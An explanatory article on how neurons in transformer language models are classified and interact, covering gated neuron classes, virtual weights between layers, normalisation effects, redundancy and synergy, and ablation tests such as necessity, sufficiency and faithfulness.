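# How Groups of Neurons Work Together in Language Models

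## Neurons and the classes they have been sorted into

A language model is a neural network that takes a stretch of text and assigns a probability to every possible next token. A token is a word or part of a word. Most current models are transformers, which are stacks of layers with two parts each. Attention carries information from one token's position to another. The multilayer perceptron (MLP) works on each position separately, and its hidden units are the model's neurons. GPT2-medium, a small model by present standards, has 98,304 neurons. Researchers who study how these networks work have spent much of their effort on single neurons. They have looked at what activates a neuron or which words it makes more likely, and they have sorted many neurons into classes. They know much less about how neurons act together to produce a behaviour.

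### What a neuron reads and writes

The model keeps a vector for each token, called the residual stream, with hundreds or thousands of coordinates. The attention and MLP parts of each layer read a normalised copy of this vector, compute an output and add it to the stream. Because they only add, each layer's output stays in the stream unless a later component adds something that cancels it. After the last layer, the model multiplies the stream by its unembedding matrix, which holds one direction for each token in the vocabulary. This gives each vocabulary token a score, called a logit, and a final step converts the logits into probabilities.

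A stream that points along the unembedding direction of "review" is therefore a provisional guess that "review" comes next. Gerstner and Schütze (2025) use this interpretation throughout *Understanding Gated Neurons in Transformers from Their Input-Output Functionality* and treat directions in the stream as concepts. They regard it as an aid to intuition, and their classification works without it.

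In older models such as GPT-2 and OPT, a neuron has one reading weight and one output weight, both of them vectors of the same length as the stream:

activation = σ(w_in · x + b)

Here x is the normalised stream, and the dot product w_in · x measures how far x points along the reading weight w_in. The constant b shifts the result, and σ is a function that passes positive values and blocks most or all of any negative value. The neuron then multiplies its output weight w_out by the activation and adds the product to the stream, so the activation changes how much the neuron writes but not the direction.

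Llama, OLMo, Gemma and most other recent families use gated neurons, which have two reading weights:

activation = Swish(w_gate · x) × (w_in · x)

As before, the neuron adds activation × w_out to the stream. Swish(t) = t / (1 + e^(−t)) is close to t when t is large and close to zero when t is very negative. (Gemma uses a similar curve, GELU, instead.) Suppose the gate reading w_gate · x is 2 and the linear reading w_in · x is 3. Swish(2) is about 1.76, so the activation is about 1.76 × 3 ≈ 5.3, and the neuron adds a large multiple of its output direction. If the linear reading is −3 instead, the activation is about −5.3 and the neuron subtracts that direction. An ungated neuron can't subtract much of its output direction, because its activation is never more than slightly negative. Swish dips slightly below zero for negative inputs, so a closed gate lets through a small contribution with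 the sign reversed.

Any gated neuron has four regimes, one for each combination of signs of its two readings. *GLUScope* (Gerstner and Schütze, 2026) presents a tool that shows text examples for each regime separately. The paper also groups existing studies into those on what makes a neuron active, those on what its output does, and a smaller number on how the two are related.

### Sorting by context and by effect

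Voita, Ferrando and Nalmpantis (2023), in *Neurons in Large Language Models*, took the first approach with OPT, a family of models from 125 million to 66 billion parameters. OPT's neurons use ReLU, which outputs exactly zero for negative inputs, so each neuron is either on or off. To find token detectors, they picked neurons for which at most five tokens account for 95% of the activations. They then dropped any token that switches the neuron on less than 95% of the time, and kept the neuron if the remaining tokens still covered 95% of its activations. In the largest model, 5,351 neurons pass. Most respond to variants of one word, such as "title", "titles" and "Title". The same approach extends to n-gram detectors, which respond to particular sequences of two or three tokens.

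Voita and colleagues identified positional neurons, which respond to a token's position and hardly at all to which token it is. They computed the mutual information between position and each neuron's activity, which measures how much knowing the position helps predict whether the neuron is active, and kept neurons that scored above 0.05. Some of these neurons are active within certain ranges of positions and inactive everywhere else, whatever the text. Many other neurons in the early half of the network never activated on more than 20 million tokens. These "dead" neurons make up over 70% of the neurons in some layers of the 66-billion-parameter model.

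Researchers also sort neurons by their effect on the output. Comparing a neuron's output weight with the unembedding direction of every token shows which logits the neuron would raise or lower. Most neurons affect the vocabulary diffusely, but some affect a small, coherent set of tokens far more than the rest. *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models* (Gurnee, Horsley and colleagues, 2024) calls a neuron that raises such a set a prediction neuron and one that lowers it a suppression neuron. One suppression neuron in the paper makes every whole number between 1700 and 2050 less likely, which in practice means years. Partition neurons divide the vocabulary more broadly, raising one large part of it and lowering another. Prediction and suppression neurons are in late layers, with suppression neurons typically coming after prediction neurons. The paper also describes entropy neurons, which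 change how spread out the whole prediction is. *Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models* (Stolfo, Wu and colleagues) studies these together with a new kind, token frequency neurons.

Gurnee and colleagues compared existing GPT-2 models that differ only in their random starting weights, and looked for neurons that are active on the same inputs in all of them. Between 1% and 5% of neurons met this criterion, including 1,253 of the 98,304 in GPT2-medium. These "universal" neurons usually have a clear interpretation, such as responding to a letter of the alphabet, a comma just before the current token, or medical text. The percentage applies to families defined by activity, not to prediction and suppression neurons, which they identified from weights. Even so, context labels leave most of the network undescribed, partly because many neurons respond to several unrelated things.

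The token detectors in OPT suggest a reason to study a neuron's inputs and outputs together. One neuron in the 66-billion-parameter model responds to "weather" by promoting "patterns" and "conditions", both natural continuations, and suppressing "weather" itself. Over 80% of the token detectors likewise suppress the token that triggers them. An analysis of only the inputs, or only the most promoted tokens, misses this suppression.

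### Sorting by how writing relates to reading

Gerstner and Schütze based a full classification of gated neurons on that relation. They measure it with cosine similarity, which is 1 when two vectors point the same way, 0 when they are at right angles and −1 when they are opposed. They use two cosines, the first between w_in and w_out and the second between w_gate and w_out. They ignore the sign of the second because reversing both w_in and w_out flips it without changing the neuron's behaviour, since the two minus signs cancel in the neuron's output.

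When a neuron's three weights all lie along "review" and the stream points to "review", the neuron adds more "review" if w_in and w_out agree (enrichment) and subtracts it if they are opposed (depletion). The neuron is conditional if its gate instead reads something else, such as whether a verb is likely next. Where a verb is likely, it amplifies or counteracts whatever the stream holds along "review", whether positive or negative. In a proportional change neuron, the gate and the output share a direction, and the value w_in reads along another direction sets the amount and sign of what the neuron writes. An orthogonal output neuron writes along neither of the directions it reads.

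The table lists each class with its rule and a neuron from OLMo-7B that Gerstner and Schütze examined in detail. They count a cosine as clearly different from zero if it is above 0.5 or below −0.5.

| Class | w_in and w_out | w_gate and w_out | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enrichment | aligned | aligned or opposed | raises "review" where the stream already points to "review" |
| Conditional enrichment | aligned | neither | raises "well" after "Oh", where both readings indicate "well" |
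| Depletion | opposed | aligned or opposed | lowers "again" in places where "meanwhile" or "instead" follows |
| Conditional depletion | opposed | neither | finds "these" absent but "nowadays" likely, and raises "these" (as in "these days") |
| Proportional change | neither | aligned or opposed | raises "when" in proportion to signs of time-related words |
| Orthogonal output | neither | neither | raises "there" after "here or" |

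These six examples are favorable ones, because Gerstner and Schütze searched only among prediction and suppression neurons and mostly chose the clearest one in each class. As a result, the examples come from the last few layers. Gerstner and Schütze acknowledge that this could be called cherry-picking. The classification itself requires only the model's weights, not text, so it assigns every neuron in a model to a class.

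They applied it to 12 models from the Gemma, Llama, OLMo, Mistral, Qwen and Yi families, ranging from half a billion to nine billion parameters, and present Llama-3.2-3B as representative. About 25% of its neurons write along a direction they read, rising to as much as 50% in layers 7 to 11 of 28. More than 80% of these are conditional enrichment neurons, so that class makes up at least a fifth of all the model's neurons. The few neurons in late layers that write along a direction they read are more often proportional change or depletion neurons. The median cosine between w_in and w_out follows a similar pattern in all 12 models, positive in the early and middle layers and negative at the end. More than half the neurons in those final layers therefore have a negative cosine, but most of them fall short of the threshold for depletion neurons.

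The classes look more like regions of one continuous distribution than separate groups. A border at 0.5 is strict by one standard, because two random directions in a space of 3,000 dimensions almost always have a cosine within 0.05 of zero. But when Gerstner and Schütze plotted each neuron by its cosines, they found no separate cluster of orthogonal output neurons around zero. Many neurons with that label belong to the same cloud as the conditional enrichment neurons but fall short of the border. Few neurons reach the ideal cosine of 1. What a neuron writes is usually related to what it reads but not identical, so Gerstner and Schütze speak of enrichment rather than amplification. For example, a neuron might detect "Ireland" and add "Dublin".

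The layers in which each class appears also seem to depend on the architecture. In GPT-2, which has no gates, neurons that write against what they read are mostly in earlier layers, and OPT's self-suppressing token detectors are also in early layers. For gated models, Gerstner and Schütze propose that enrichment neurons build up related concepts in the early and middle layers, while depletion neurons remove what is no longer needed for the prediction. They present this as a hypothesis to be tested by removing neurons and observing what changes.

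### Two readings of one concept

In most of these neurons, w_gate and w_in are close to perpendicular. Some of them surely combine two unrelated pieces of information, but in others examined in the case studies, both weights respond to the same concept. Gerstner and Schütze call this double checking.

A two-dimensional example shows how a neuron with perpendicular reading weights can double-check for a concept. Let w_gate = (1,0) and w_in = (0,1), and let the concept be the direction u = (1,1). The cosine of u with each weight is about 0.71, so both respond to it. A second neuron, for comparison, has both reading weights equal to (1,0). A stream at (3,3), which points along u, gives either neuron an activation of about 8.6. At (3,−1), the single-direction neuron still has an activation of about 8.6 because it does not read the second coordinate, while the double-checking neuron drops to about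 −2.9. The single-direction neuron is strongly positive over half the plane, and the double-checking neuron only over a quarter. Double-checking thus picks out the concept more precisely, which may be why conditional classes outnumber unconditional ones. Perpendicular weights make double-checking possible but do not establish that a particular neuron does it. The direct evidence comes from inspecting a handful of neurons.

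### Labels in use, and two later terms

A class assigned from a neuron's weights also doesn't always predict what the neuron does in a given context. One example is the depletion neuron for "again". Using GLUScope, Gerstner and Schütze recorded the signs of its gate and linear readings over about 20 million tokens of text. In 67.7% of cases the gate reading was positive and the linear reading negative, and there the neuron suppresses "again", as its class suggests. In 17.34% both readings were negative. The strongest of these cases occur where "again" is the correct next token or a plausible one, for instance after "once", and there the neuron promotes it. These activations are small, at most 1.58 compared with extremes of 3.48 and −5.12 elsewhere, so a list of the neuron's strongest activations would omit them.

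In the recordings, the more closely a neuron's output aligns with its linear input, the less often its gate is open, so the weight-based classes do relate to behaviour in this one respect.

*Closed Gates Leak* (Dam and Gopalakrishnan, 2026) divides all neurons into two newer, looser classes, strengthening and weakening, terms it takes from a 2026 paper on weakening neurons by Gerstner, AlQuabeh, Inui and Schütze. A neuron is strengthening if its output weight has a positive dot product with its linear input weight, and weakening otherwise. The gate's alignment does not affect the classification. Before taking the product, Dam and Gopalakrishnan scale each coordinate by the gain, a learned factor that the model applies when it normalises the stream. A neuron with a cosine of 0.1 will therefore normally count as strengthening, though it is far too weakly aligned to be an enrichment neuron.

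The counts differ greatly. Across ten gated models, between 53% and 91% of the neurons in the middle layers are strengthening. So "most neurons strengthen what they read" and "about a quarter of neurons write along a direction they read" can both be true of the same model. The threshold is suited to studying what an individual neuron does. Dam and Gopalakrishnan studied how a whole layer responds to a small change in its input, where even slight alignments matter because the response is a sum over thousands of neurons.

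### A class is not yet a group

All of these schemes describe one neuron at a time. Two conditional enrichment neurons have weights of a similar shape, but one may concern "review" and the other "well". They may never be active on the same token, and removing one may make no difference to what the other contributes. Neurons that share a class therefore don't necessarily form a group, which requires them to produce something jointly. The members of a group may well come from different classes. For example, a prediction neuron and a suppression neuron have opposite labels but may belong to the same group if they adjust the same logit.

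Voita and colleagues found ten positional neurons in the second layer of the smallest OPT model. Together, their active ranges cover every position in the text, and none of the ten is redundant. Voita and colleagues describe this as collaboration. Calling each neuron positional puts it in a class, but saying that the ten jointly encode position is a stronger claim, about a group. The evidence is the pattern of activity, which shows that the information is present across the ten neurons. Activity alone cannot show whether later layers combine that information, or whether the model would lose track of position without the set. Gerstner and Schütze, who sort neurons into six classes, also leave for future work how neurons work together within and across those classes.

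## How one neuron can affect another

A transformer has only a few routes by which one neuron can influence another, or two neurons can influence the same output. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) introduced the description that most later work builds on. It treats the residual stream as a communication channel that does no processing itself. The paper mostly analyzes small models without MLP layers, but an appendix extends the analysis to neurons.

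### Neurons in the same layer

All the neurons in one MLP layer read the same normalised stream. None of them receives another's output, so changing one neuron's activation leaves the rest of its layer exactly as it was. Their writes meet only at the layer's output, which (apart from a constant in some models) is a plain sum:

layer output = a₁ × w_out(1) + a₂ × w_out(2) + …

Here a₁ is the first neuron's activation and w_out(1) is its output weight. *Same Task, Different Circuits* (2025) uses the same decomposition to define what a single neuron contributes. Two neurons with opposed output weights can cancel in this sum without either affecting the other. The ten positional neurons that Voita and colleagues found in one OPT layer can't affect one another while the model runs, so any division of positions among them is fixed in their weights.

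### From an earlier neuron to a later one

Let A be a neuron in an early layer and B a gated neuron in a later one. A adds a × w_out(A) to the stream, where every later layer can read it. B responds only to the extent that its reading weights have a component along w_out(A). Elhage and colleagues multiply a later layer's input weights by an earlier layer's output weights and call the results virtual weights, because they act like direct connections between layers that may be far apart. Because B is gated, it has two such connections to A, w_gate(B) · w_out(A) and w_in(B) · w_out(A).

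The classes of Gerstner and Schütze don't determine these products, because they depend only on how each neuron's weights relate to one another.

To derive A's direct effect on B, let s be the number by which normalisation divides the stream, held fixed for now, and fold the learned gain into B's reading weights. Let g and l be B's gate and linear readings without A's write. The write shifts them by

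Δg = a × (w_gate(B) · w_out(A)) / s

Δl = a × (w_in(B) · w_out(A)) / s

B's activation goes from Swish(g) × l to Swish(g + Δg) × (l + Δl). The change has three parts:

- through the gate: [Swish(g + Δg) − Swish(g)] × l
- through the linear input: Swish(g) × Δl
- through both at once: [Swish(g + Δg) − Swish(g)] × Δl

Suppose neuron B has a gate reading of 2 and a linear reading of 3, and neuron A's write raises each by 1. B's activation then rises from 5.28 to 11.43. The gate route adds 3.29, the linear route adds 1.76, and the joint effect of raising both readings adds 1.10.

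The size of A's effect on B by either route depends on B's other reading. If B's linear reading is zero, opening the gate alone doesn't change B's activation, and if it is negative, opening the gate makes the activation more negative. If the gate reading is −6, Swish(g) is about −0.015, so even a large shift in the linear reading barely changes B's activation, though such small changes can add up across a layer. The sign of a virtual weight therefore doesn't determine whether A raises or lowers B's activation, which also depends on the context and on the sign of A's own activation. As *Can Graph Learning Learn Circuits?* (2026) explains, the virtual weight covers only the linear path between a write and a read, and the nonlinear steps stay inside the components.

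Because B multiplies its two readings, two earlier neurons can also combine in B without affecting each other. Suppose both of B's readings start at zero, one earlier neuron raises the gate reading by 3, and another raises the linear reading by 3. Either neuron alone leaves B's activation at zero, but together they raise it to about 8.6.

### Through attention to other tokens

A writes at one token's position, and B may be at a later token. An attention head assigns a weight to each earlier token and to its own, with the weights summing to 1. It then adds a linearly transformed copy of what it reads at those tokens to the stream at its own token. If the head gives A's token the weight α, this route shifts B's linear reading, leaving out normalisation, by

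Δl = a × α × (w_in(B) · W_head · w_out(A))

where W_head is the matrix the head applies to whatever it copies. The gate reading has the same formula with w_gate(B). Elhage and colleagues compare the resulting set of paths, one for each head plus the direct one, to a convolution whose positions depend on the text.

The formula treats α as fixed, but A can change α too. A head computes its attention weights by comparing a query from the current token with a key from each token it can attend to, and A's write can contribute to either. If the write increases the attention on A's token, every other token gets less. A can therefore reduce the influence of neurons at other tokens without changing their writes.

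### Through normalisation

Before each layer reads the stream, and again before the unembedding, the model normalises it. Baroni, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025), in *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time*, give the standard formula for LayerNorm:

LN(x) = (x − μ) / σ × γ + β

Here μ is the mean of the stream's coordinates, σ is their standard deviation, and γ and β are learned. RMSNorm, the common alternative, does not subtract the mean. In both cases, a large write increases the divisor, which shrinks everything else in the stream. If the stream has length 10 and a neuron adds a perpendicular vector of length 10, the new length is about 14.1, and every reading of the original content falls by 29%. This affects even neurons whose reading weights are perpendicular to the new write, so almost any component can affect almost any later one.

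Elhage and colleagues treat normalisation as a variable scaling and leave it out of their analysis. Baroni and colleagues measured how much this shortcut matters for attention heads in GPT-2 Small. They estimated each head's effect on the correct token's logit with the final normalisation's divisor frozen, then compared that with the effect of subtracting the head's output and recomputing the divisor. The frozen estimates were off by 49% of the average effect. They also fine-tuned a version of the model in which fixed linear steps replace normalisation. In that version, the two calculations agree exactly, and the loss on OpenWebText is only 0.07 higher than that of a copy fine-tuned for equally long with normalisation.

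Treating the final divisor as fixed seems to work better for most single neurons. Stolfo and colleagues set final-layer neurons to their average activation, once with the divisor free to change and once with it fixed. The two results barely differed for 100 randomly chosen neurons, but they differed substantially for six entropy neurons. One neuron usually writes much less than an attention head, which may explain part of the contrast with Baroni and colleagues' result. The two papers also measured different outputs, one the loss and the other a single logit. Fixing the divisor is riskier when researchers remove a large group of neurons at once, because the group's combined write may be large even if each neuron's is small.

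### What the weights can reveal

Researchers can compute virtual weights without running the model on text, so they can do it for every pair of neurons. Wang (2026), in *The Communication Map of a Transformer*, did this for seven models without gated neurons. GPT-2 small has about 620 million pairs made up of one neuron and another in a later layer. In 140,927 of them, the cosine between the earlier neuron's output weight and the later one's reading weight is at least 0.2 in absolute value. Random directions would produce about 14 such pairs. Only about one pair in 4,400 reaches this threshold, and most pairs have cosines close to what chance would produce.

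Wang also checked whether strongly linked neurons are active together. For pairs with an absolute cosine of 0.5 or more, the median absolute correlation between activations on ordinary text was 0.31, compared with 0.03 for random pairs. This suggests that the model uses many of these links. But two neurons may also correlate because they respond to the same words, and Wang's ablation experiments concern attention heads. Wang describes the map as showing which channels the weights permit, not the activity on them.

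Some large products are probably accidental. Elhage and colleagues point out that at layer 25 of a 50-layer model, the neurons in earlier layers outnumber the stream's dimensions by about 100 to 1. With so few dimensions to share, unrelated neurons inevitably overlap. *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model* documents an example in a one-layer transformer, although its links run between tokens, learned features and outputs rather than between neurons. The largest virtual weight from the token "IN" directly to the outputs favours "utions", as if to continue a word. In the training data "utions" never follows "IN", so this link makes the prediction worse whenever it has any effect. Across the model, the size of a virtual weight was a poor guide to its usefulness. Removing the 70% of links with the least effect on the output raised the loss by only 0.01 nats.

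The same work cites an earlier observation that in Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial model from Anthropic, many pairs of features with a virtual weight between them were never active together in millions of tokens. If A is active only in French text and B's gate opens only in computer code, their product may be large but never have an effect. The weights give the strength and direction of a possible link. Its actual effect also depends on A's activation, B's two readings, the attention weights and the divisor, which can be found only by running the model on text. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) freeze several of these quantities so that the remaining calculation is linear, which lets them score links on a real prompt.

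### Direct and total effects

A's direct effect on B is the change that A's write causes in B when every component between them keeps its original output. The total effect also includes the effects of those components responding to A. A third neuron might read A's write and pass on a related signal, which adds to the effect on B, or it might cancel the write before B can read it.

Researchers define a neuron's direct effect on the output in different ways. Stolfo and colleagues hold the final normalisation's divisor fixed when they measure it, while Baroni and colleagues let the divisor change and still call the result direct. An entropy neuron therefore has a small direct effect by the first definition and a much larger one by the second.

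A component can contribute a lot to a model's output even if removing it has a small total effect. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026) examines GPT-2 small on sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", where the right continuation is "Mary". The model's margin for the right answer is normally 2.57. Removing the three attention heads mainly responsible for supplying the name lowers it by only 0.28, because backup heads take over. Removing all eleven heads together, including the backups, lowers it by 1.30, while the drops from removing each head separately add up to only 0.67.

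*The Curse of Multiple Mediators* (2026) finds a similar pattern among whole MLP layers in the same model, using prompts that give the year an event began and leave the model to complete a later year. Removing one early layer lowers the logit difference between right and wrong years by 0.374, removing the next lowers it by 0.517, and removing both lowers it by 1.107. The joint loss is larger than the sum of the separate losses, 0.891, which suggests that the second layer partly compensates when the first is missing. If the first layer merely supplied input to the second, the joint loss would be smaller than the sum, because removing the first would already take away part of the second's contribution. Neither experiment involves single neurons, but neurons also receive input from earlier components, so the same kind of compensation is possible among them.

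### When effects add up and when they don't

The last step that can make neurons interact is the softmax, which turns logits into probabilities. It raises e to the power of each logit and divides by the total over the vocabulary, so each token's probability depends on all the logits. With only two candidate tokens, the probability of the first is

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−gap))

where the gap is its logit minus the other's. Suppose the gap is 0 and two neurons in the last layer each add 2 to it, with the divisor fixed. One neuron raises the probability from 0.50 to 0.88, and both raise it to 0.98. In logits they are perfectly additive. In probability, whichever neuron comes second seems to add only 0.10, although it does exactly what the other one does.

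The apparent relationship also changes with the starting gap:

| Starting gap | Neither neuron | One neuron | Both neurons | Gain from one | Gain from both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.88 | 0.98 | 0.38 | 0.48 |
| −2 | 0.12 | 0.50 | 0.88 | 0.38 | 0.76 |
| −4 | 0.02 | 0.12 | 0.50 | 0.10 | 0.48 |

The same two neurons fall short of the sum of their separate gains in the first row, match it in the second and far exceed it in the third. Four terms describe these relationships. They require a stated output measure and a starting point with both neurons off:

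- Additive neurons have a joint effect equal to the sum of their separate effects.
- Redundant neurons push the same way, but their joint effect is smaller than that sum.
- Synergistic neurons have a joint effect larger than the sum, like the pair that activates B only by acting on both of its readings.
- Opposed neurons push the output measure in opposite directions.

Two neurons are opposed if they push a measure in opposite directions, and their effects can still be additive. Whether they are opposed also depends on the measure. Suppose one neuron raises the logit of "review" by 3 and that of "article" by 2, while another raises them by 1 and 3. Both raise the logit of "review", but the first raises it by 1 relative to "article", and the second lowers it by 2 relative to "article".

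Logits are arguably a good default measure. *Logical Activation Functions* (2021) notes that, by a form of Bayes' rule, independent pieces of evidence add when probabilities are expressed as log-odds, and the difference between two tokens' logits is their log-odds. But probabilities are closer to the model's behavior, and raw logits can mislead when other tokens take up much of the probability. *Beyond Patching* (2026) also reports differences in probability for such cases.

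The choice between probability and logit difference can change an experiment's conclusion. *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (2023) tested which MLP layers and token positions matter when GPT-2 XL recalls a fact. The last token of the subject stood out more when effects were measured in probability (a ratio of 4.33) than in logit difference (1.22). Measuring probability can also miss components that push against an answer. For example, if the logit difference is already −4, lowering it by another 2 reduces the probability by less than 0.02.

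Researchers usually remove neurons from a working model, which reverses the comparison. Removing redundant neurons together has a larger effect than the sum of the effects of removing each alone. In the first row of the table, removing one neuron causes a drop of 0.10, and removing both causes a drop of 0.48. *Large-scale Neuron Community Discovery Reveals Neuron-Sparse Behaviors in Language Models* (2026) reports this pattern in a set of six neurons it calls redundant. Removing any one shifts the prediction by a KL divergence of only 0.06 to 0.07, but removing a particular three shifts it by 2.20. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (2024) makes the related point that if an output requires two components, disabling either one changes the output, but restoring only one to a disabled circuit has no effect.

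Some studies define synergy and redundancy without reference to interventions. *A Brain-like Synergistic Core in LLMs Drives Behaviour and Learning* (2026) ranks attention heads by synergy and redundancy calculated from their activity, and only then tests the effect of removing the highest-ranked heads. Two heads can be synergistic in this sense even if their joint effect on a prediction is no greater than the sum of their separate effects.

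## Testing whether a group of neurons works as a unit

Researchers test a proposed group by overwriting some of a model's activations while it runs and measuring how the prediction changes. They overwrite the group to see whether the prediction depends on it, and overwrite the neurons around it to see whether the group is enough without them.

### Necessity, sufficiency and layer necessity

Shilov and colleagues give formulas for both in *Large-scale Neuron Community Discovery Reveals Neuron-Sparse Behaviors in Language Models*, which studies Llama-3.1-8B. Let p be the untouched model's distribution over next tokens and q the distribution after an intervention. The KL divergence between them is

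KL(p ‖ q) = Σ p(t) × log(p(t) / q(t))

where the sum runs over every token t in the vocabulary. For a group C and a set S of layers that contain members of C, they take three measurements at the last token of a prompt:

- necessity = KL(p ‖ q₁), where q₁ is the prediction with C's neurons in S set to zero
- sufficiency = KL(p ‖ q₂), where q₂ is the prediction with every other neuron in S set to zero
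- layer necessity = KL(p ‖ q₃), where q₃ is the prediction with all the neurons in S set to zero

A group passes on a prompt if its necessity and layer necessity scores are both at least 0.7 and its sufficiency score, for which lower is better, is at most 0.2. The tests for sufficiency and layer necessity leave intact a few "always on" neurons, which rank among the most important on more than 20% of prompts.

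To get a sense of these thresholds, suppose there are only two candidate tokens and the model gives the first a probability of 0.90. If that probability drops to about 0.62, the divergence is 0.2 using natural logarithms, and if it drops to about 0.33, the divergence is 0.7.

Layer necessity rules out cases where a group passes the sufficiency test only because the layers in S don't matter. If those layers contribute nothing on some prompt, zeroing all their neurons leaves the prediction intact, so any group passes, even an empty one.

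It also rules out a less obvious case, in which a group passes both of the other tests. Suppose the right token leads the wrong one by 4 logits. The group adds 5 to that lead and the other neurons in its layers subtract 5. Without the group, the lead becomes −1 and the divergence is about 1.2, so the group counts as necessary. Without the other neurons, the lead rises to 9, but the divergence is only 0.07 because the model was already confident, so the group also counts as sufficient. Removing the group and the other neurons together leaves the lead at 4, which shows that the model needs the group only to cancel the other neurons' effect.

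Even a group that passes all three tests is sufficient only to replace the neurons of those layers, because attention and the rest of the MLP layers keep running.

### Faithfulness and completeness

Arora and colleagues use a different pair of measures, taken from Marks and colleagues (2025). They tested circuits on subject-verb agreement, where the model must continue "The parents" with "are" and not "is". Let m(C) be the average logit difference between the right and wrong verbs when the circuit C runs normally and every other candidate neuron's activation is fixed at its average. The same difference is m(all) for the full model, m(none) when every candidate neuron is fixed at its average, and m(rest) when only the circuit's neurons are.

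faithfulness = (m(C) − m(none)) / (m(all) − m(none))

completeness = (m(rest) − m(none)) / (m(all) − m(none))

A perfect circuit scores 1 on faithfulness and 0 on completeness. If the full model's logit difference is 4 and the fully ablated model's is 1, a circuit that reaches 3.7 on its own has a faithfulness of 0.9. If the model without the circuit still reaches 1.6, the circuit's completeness is 0.2, so the rest of the model still produces a fifth of the behaviour.

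These scores detect different failures from sufficiency and necessity, although they look like rescaled versions of them. KL divergence rises when any part of the prediction changes, including parts unrelated to the verb. The normalised scores depend only on the two verbs, so a circuit can score as fully faithful even when the model's other predictions become much worse. Arora and colleagues also average before dividing, so overshooting on some prompts can offset failures on others.

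"Completeness" also has more than one meaning. Originally, a circuit was complete if it responded like the full model whenever researchers knocked out the same parts of both. Checking this fully would require testing every subset of the circuit, so later work often removes the whole circuit and measures how far performance falls. *Conditional Co-Ablation* uses the original definition but tests only one knockout, that of the three heads that normally supply the name in its GPT-2 small task.

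### Why removing one neuron at a time misleads

Take two neurons, A and B, and let v(A) be the model's score on some measure when A works and B is off. Define v(B), v(AB) and v(none) in the same way. The interaction term is

v(AB) − v(A) − v(B) + v(none)

It is zero if the effects add, negative if the neurons are redundant, and positive if they are synergistic. The table shows three simple cases.

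| Case | v(none) | v(A) | v(B) | v(AB) | Loss from removing one | Interaction | Shapley value of each |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Either is enough | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | −1 | ½ |
| Both are needed | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | +1 | ½ |
| Effects add | 0 | ½ | ½ | 1 | ½ | 0 | ½ |

In the first row, removing one neuron at a time makes both look useless, but removing both makes the model fail. In the second row, removing either neuron eliminates the behaviour, so each seems to account for all of it, and the two separate losses add up to twice the total possible loss.

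Shapley values are a standard way to divide credit. To calculate them, we add the neurons in every possible order and average what each one contributes when it is added. If either of two neurons, A and B, is enough, A contributes 1 when it comes first and 0 when it comes second. If both are necessary, these contributions are reversed. A's average is one half in both cases, so Shapley values divide the total fairly but don't show whether neurons replace each other or depend on each other.

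Many papers measure the damage from removal instead of the remaining score, which reverses the sign of the interaction. In *Conditional Co-Ablation*, removing the name-supplying heads together with their backups causes extra damage, so the interaction is negative by the definition above.

Testing pairs isn't always enough either. If any one of three neurons is enough to produce a behavior, removing two of them still has no effect. A group of n neurons has 2ⁿ subsets, so Shilov and colleagues could test all 64 subsets of a six-neuron group, but nobody could test every subset of a group of 128. *Conditional Co-Ablation* avoids listing the subsets. It measures the effect of removing a candidate from the intact model and from a model that already lacks a chosen set, then ranks candidates by how much the effect grows. This growth equals the sum of the interactions of every order between the candidate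 and the missing set.

On the GPT-2 small task, this ranking put a known backup head above a randomly chosen other head 94% of the time. The best score computed from the intact model alone did so 67% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. The paper also proves that a completely dormant backup can match an irrelevant component on every measurement of the intact model that examines one component at a time.

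### AND, OR and ADDER gates

*Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2025) sorts the links into a component by the same three patterns. An AND gate needs all its inputs, an OR gate needs any one of them, and in an ADDER gate each input contributes separately. The paper uses two kinds of intervention to distinguish them. Noising replaces one activation in a normal run with its value from a run on an altered prompt. Denoising restores one normal activation in the run on the altered prompt.

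An AND gate needs all its inputs, so noising one input breaks it, but denoising one doesn't switch it on. An OR gate needs only one input, so denoising one switches it on, but noising one leaves it working. Both methods detect ADDER links. Chen and colleagues therefore labelled a link AND if only noising found it, OR if only denoising found it, and ADDER if both did.

They checked the labels in GPT-2 small by removing one or two links into the same component. For AND links, the KL divergence was about the same whether they removed one or two. Removing a single OR link had little effect. For ADDER links, removing two did much more damage than removing one. OR gates mostly joined components with the same known function, while AND gates joined components with different functions, as expected if the labels are right.

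The gates also explain why a circuit can be faithful without being complete. The smallest faithful circuit includes every AND and ADDER link but only one link from each OR gate, because one is enough to keep the gate working. Researchers who look for the smallest sufficient group will therefore tend to discard all but one of the interchangeable members, and which one they keep may depend on the order of the search.

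These links run between attention heads and whole MLP layers, not single neurons. The labels also depend on how many links each search keeps. If the noising search keeps many more than the denoising search, some ADDER links will be mislabeled as AND links. Chen and colleagues kept the same number of links in both searches to limit this error, but the proportions of the three gates still varied with the search method, so they don't depend on the model alone.

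### What to put in place of an activation

Ablation means replacing an activation, and the result depends on the replacement. The simplest choice is zero. Arora and colleagues warn that this may create activations unlike any that arose in training, and they use averages in their main evaluation. Zero is a normal value for a single gated neuron, whose activation is near zero whenever its gate is closed. But the sufficiency test sets almost all of the 14,336 neurons in a Llama-3.1-8B layer to zero at once. This can shift the residual stream and its normalisation in ways that never occur on real text, and some of the measured damage may come from this shift rather than from missing information.

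Mean ablation keeps a neuron's average contribution and removes only the variation around it, so its effect depends on which prompts are used to compute the average. If they all end in "an", the ablation keeps most of what a neuron for "an" writes.

A third option is to copy the activation from a matched prompt with a different answer. Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, use such pairs to put all the methods on one scale. Their prompts ask whether a statement is true or false, and each statement has a partner that differs only in the fact it asserts. If a neuron's activation is a on one prompt and a′ on its partner, with midpoint M, then setting it to v gives a dose of

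λ = 2(v − M) / (a − a′)

The dose is 1 when the neuron keeps its own activation, 0 at the midpoint, where it no longer distinguishes the two prompts, and −1 when it takes its partner's activation. If a is 3 and a′ is 1, setting the neuron to zero gives a dose of −2, which goes well beyond removing the signal and even beyond reversing it. If a is 3.0 and a′ is 2.8, setting it to zero gives a dose of −29. Mean ablation gives a dose near zero on average over a balanced set of prompts, but the dose can be far from zero for pairs with a small difference.

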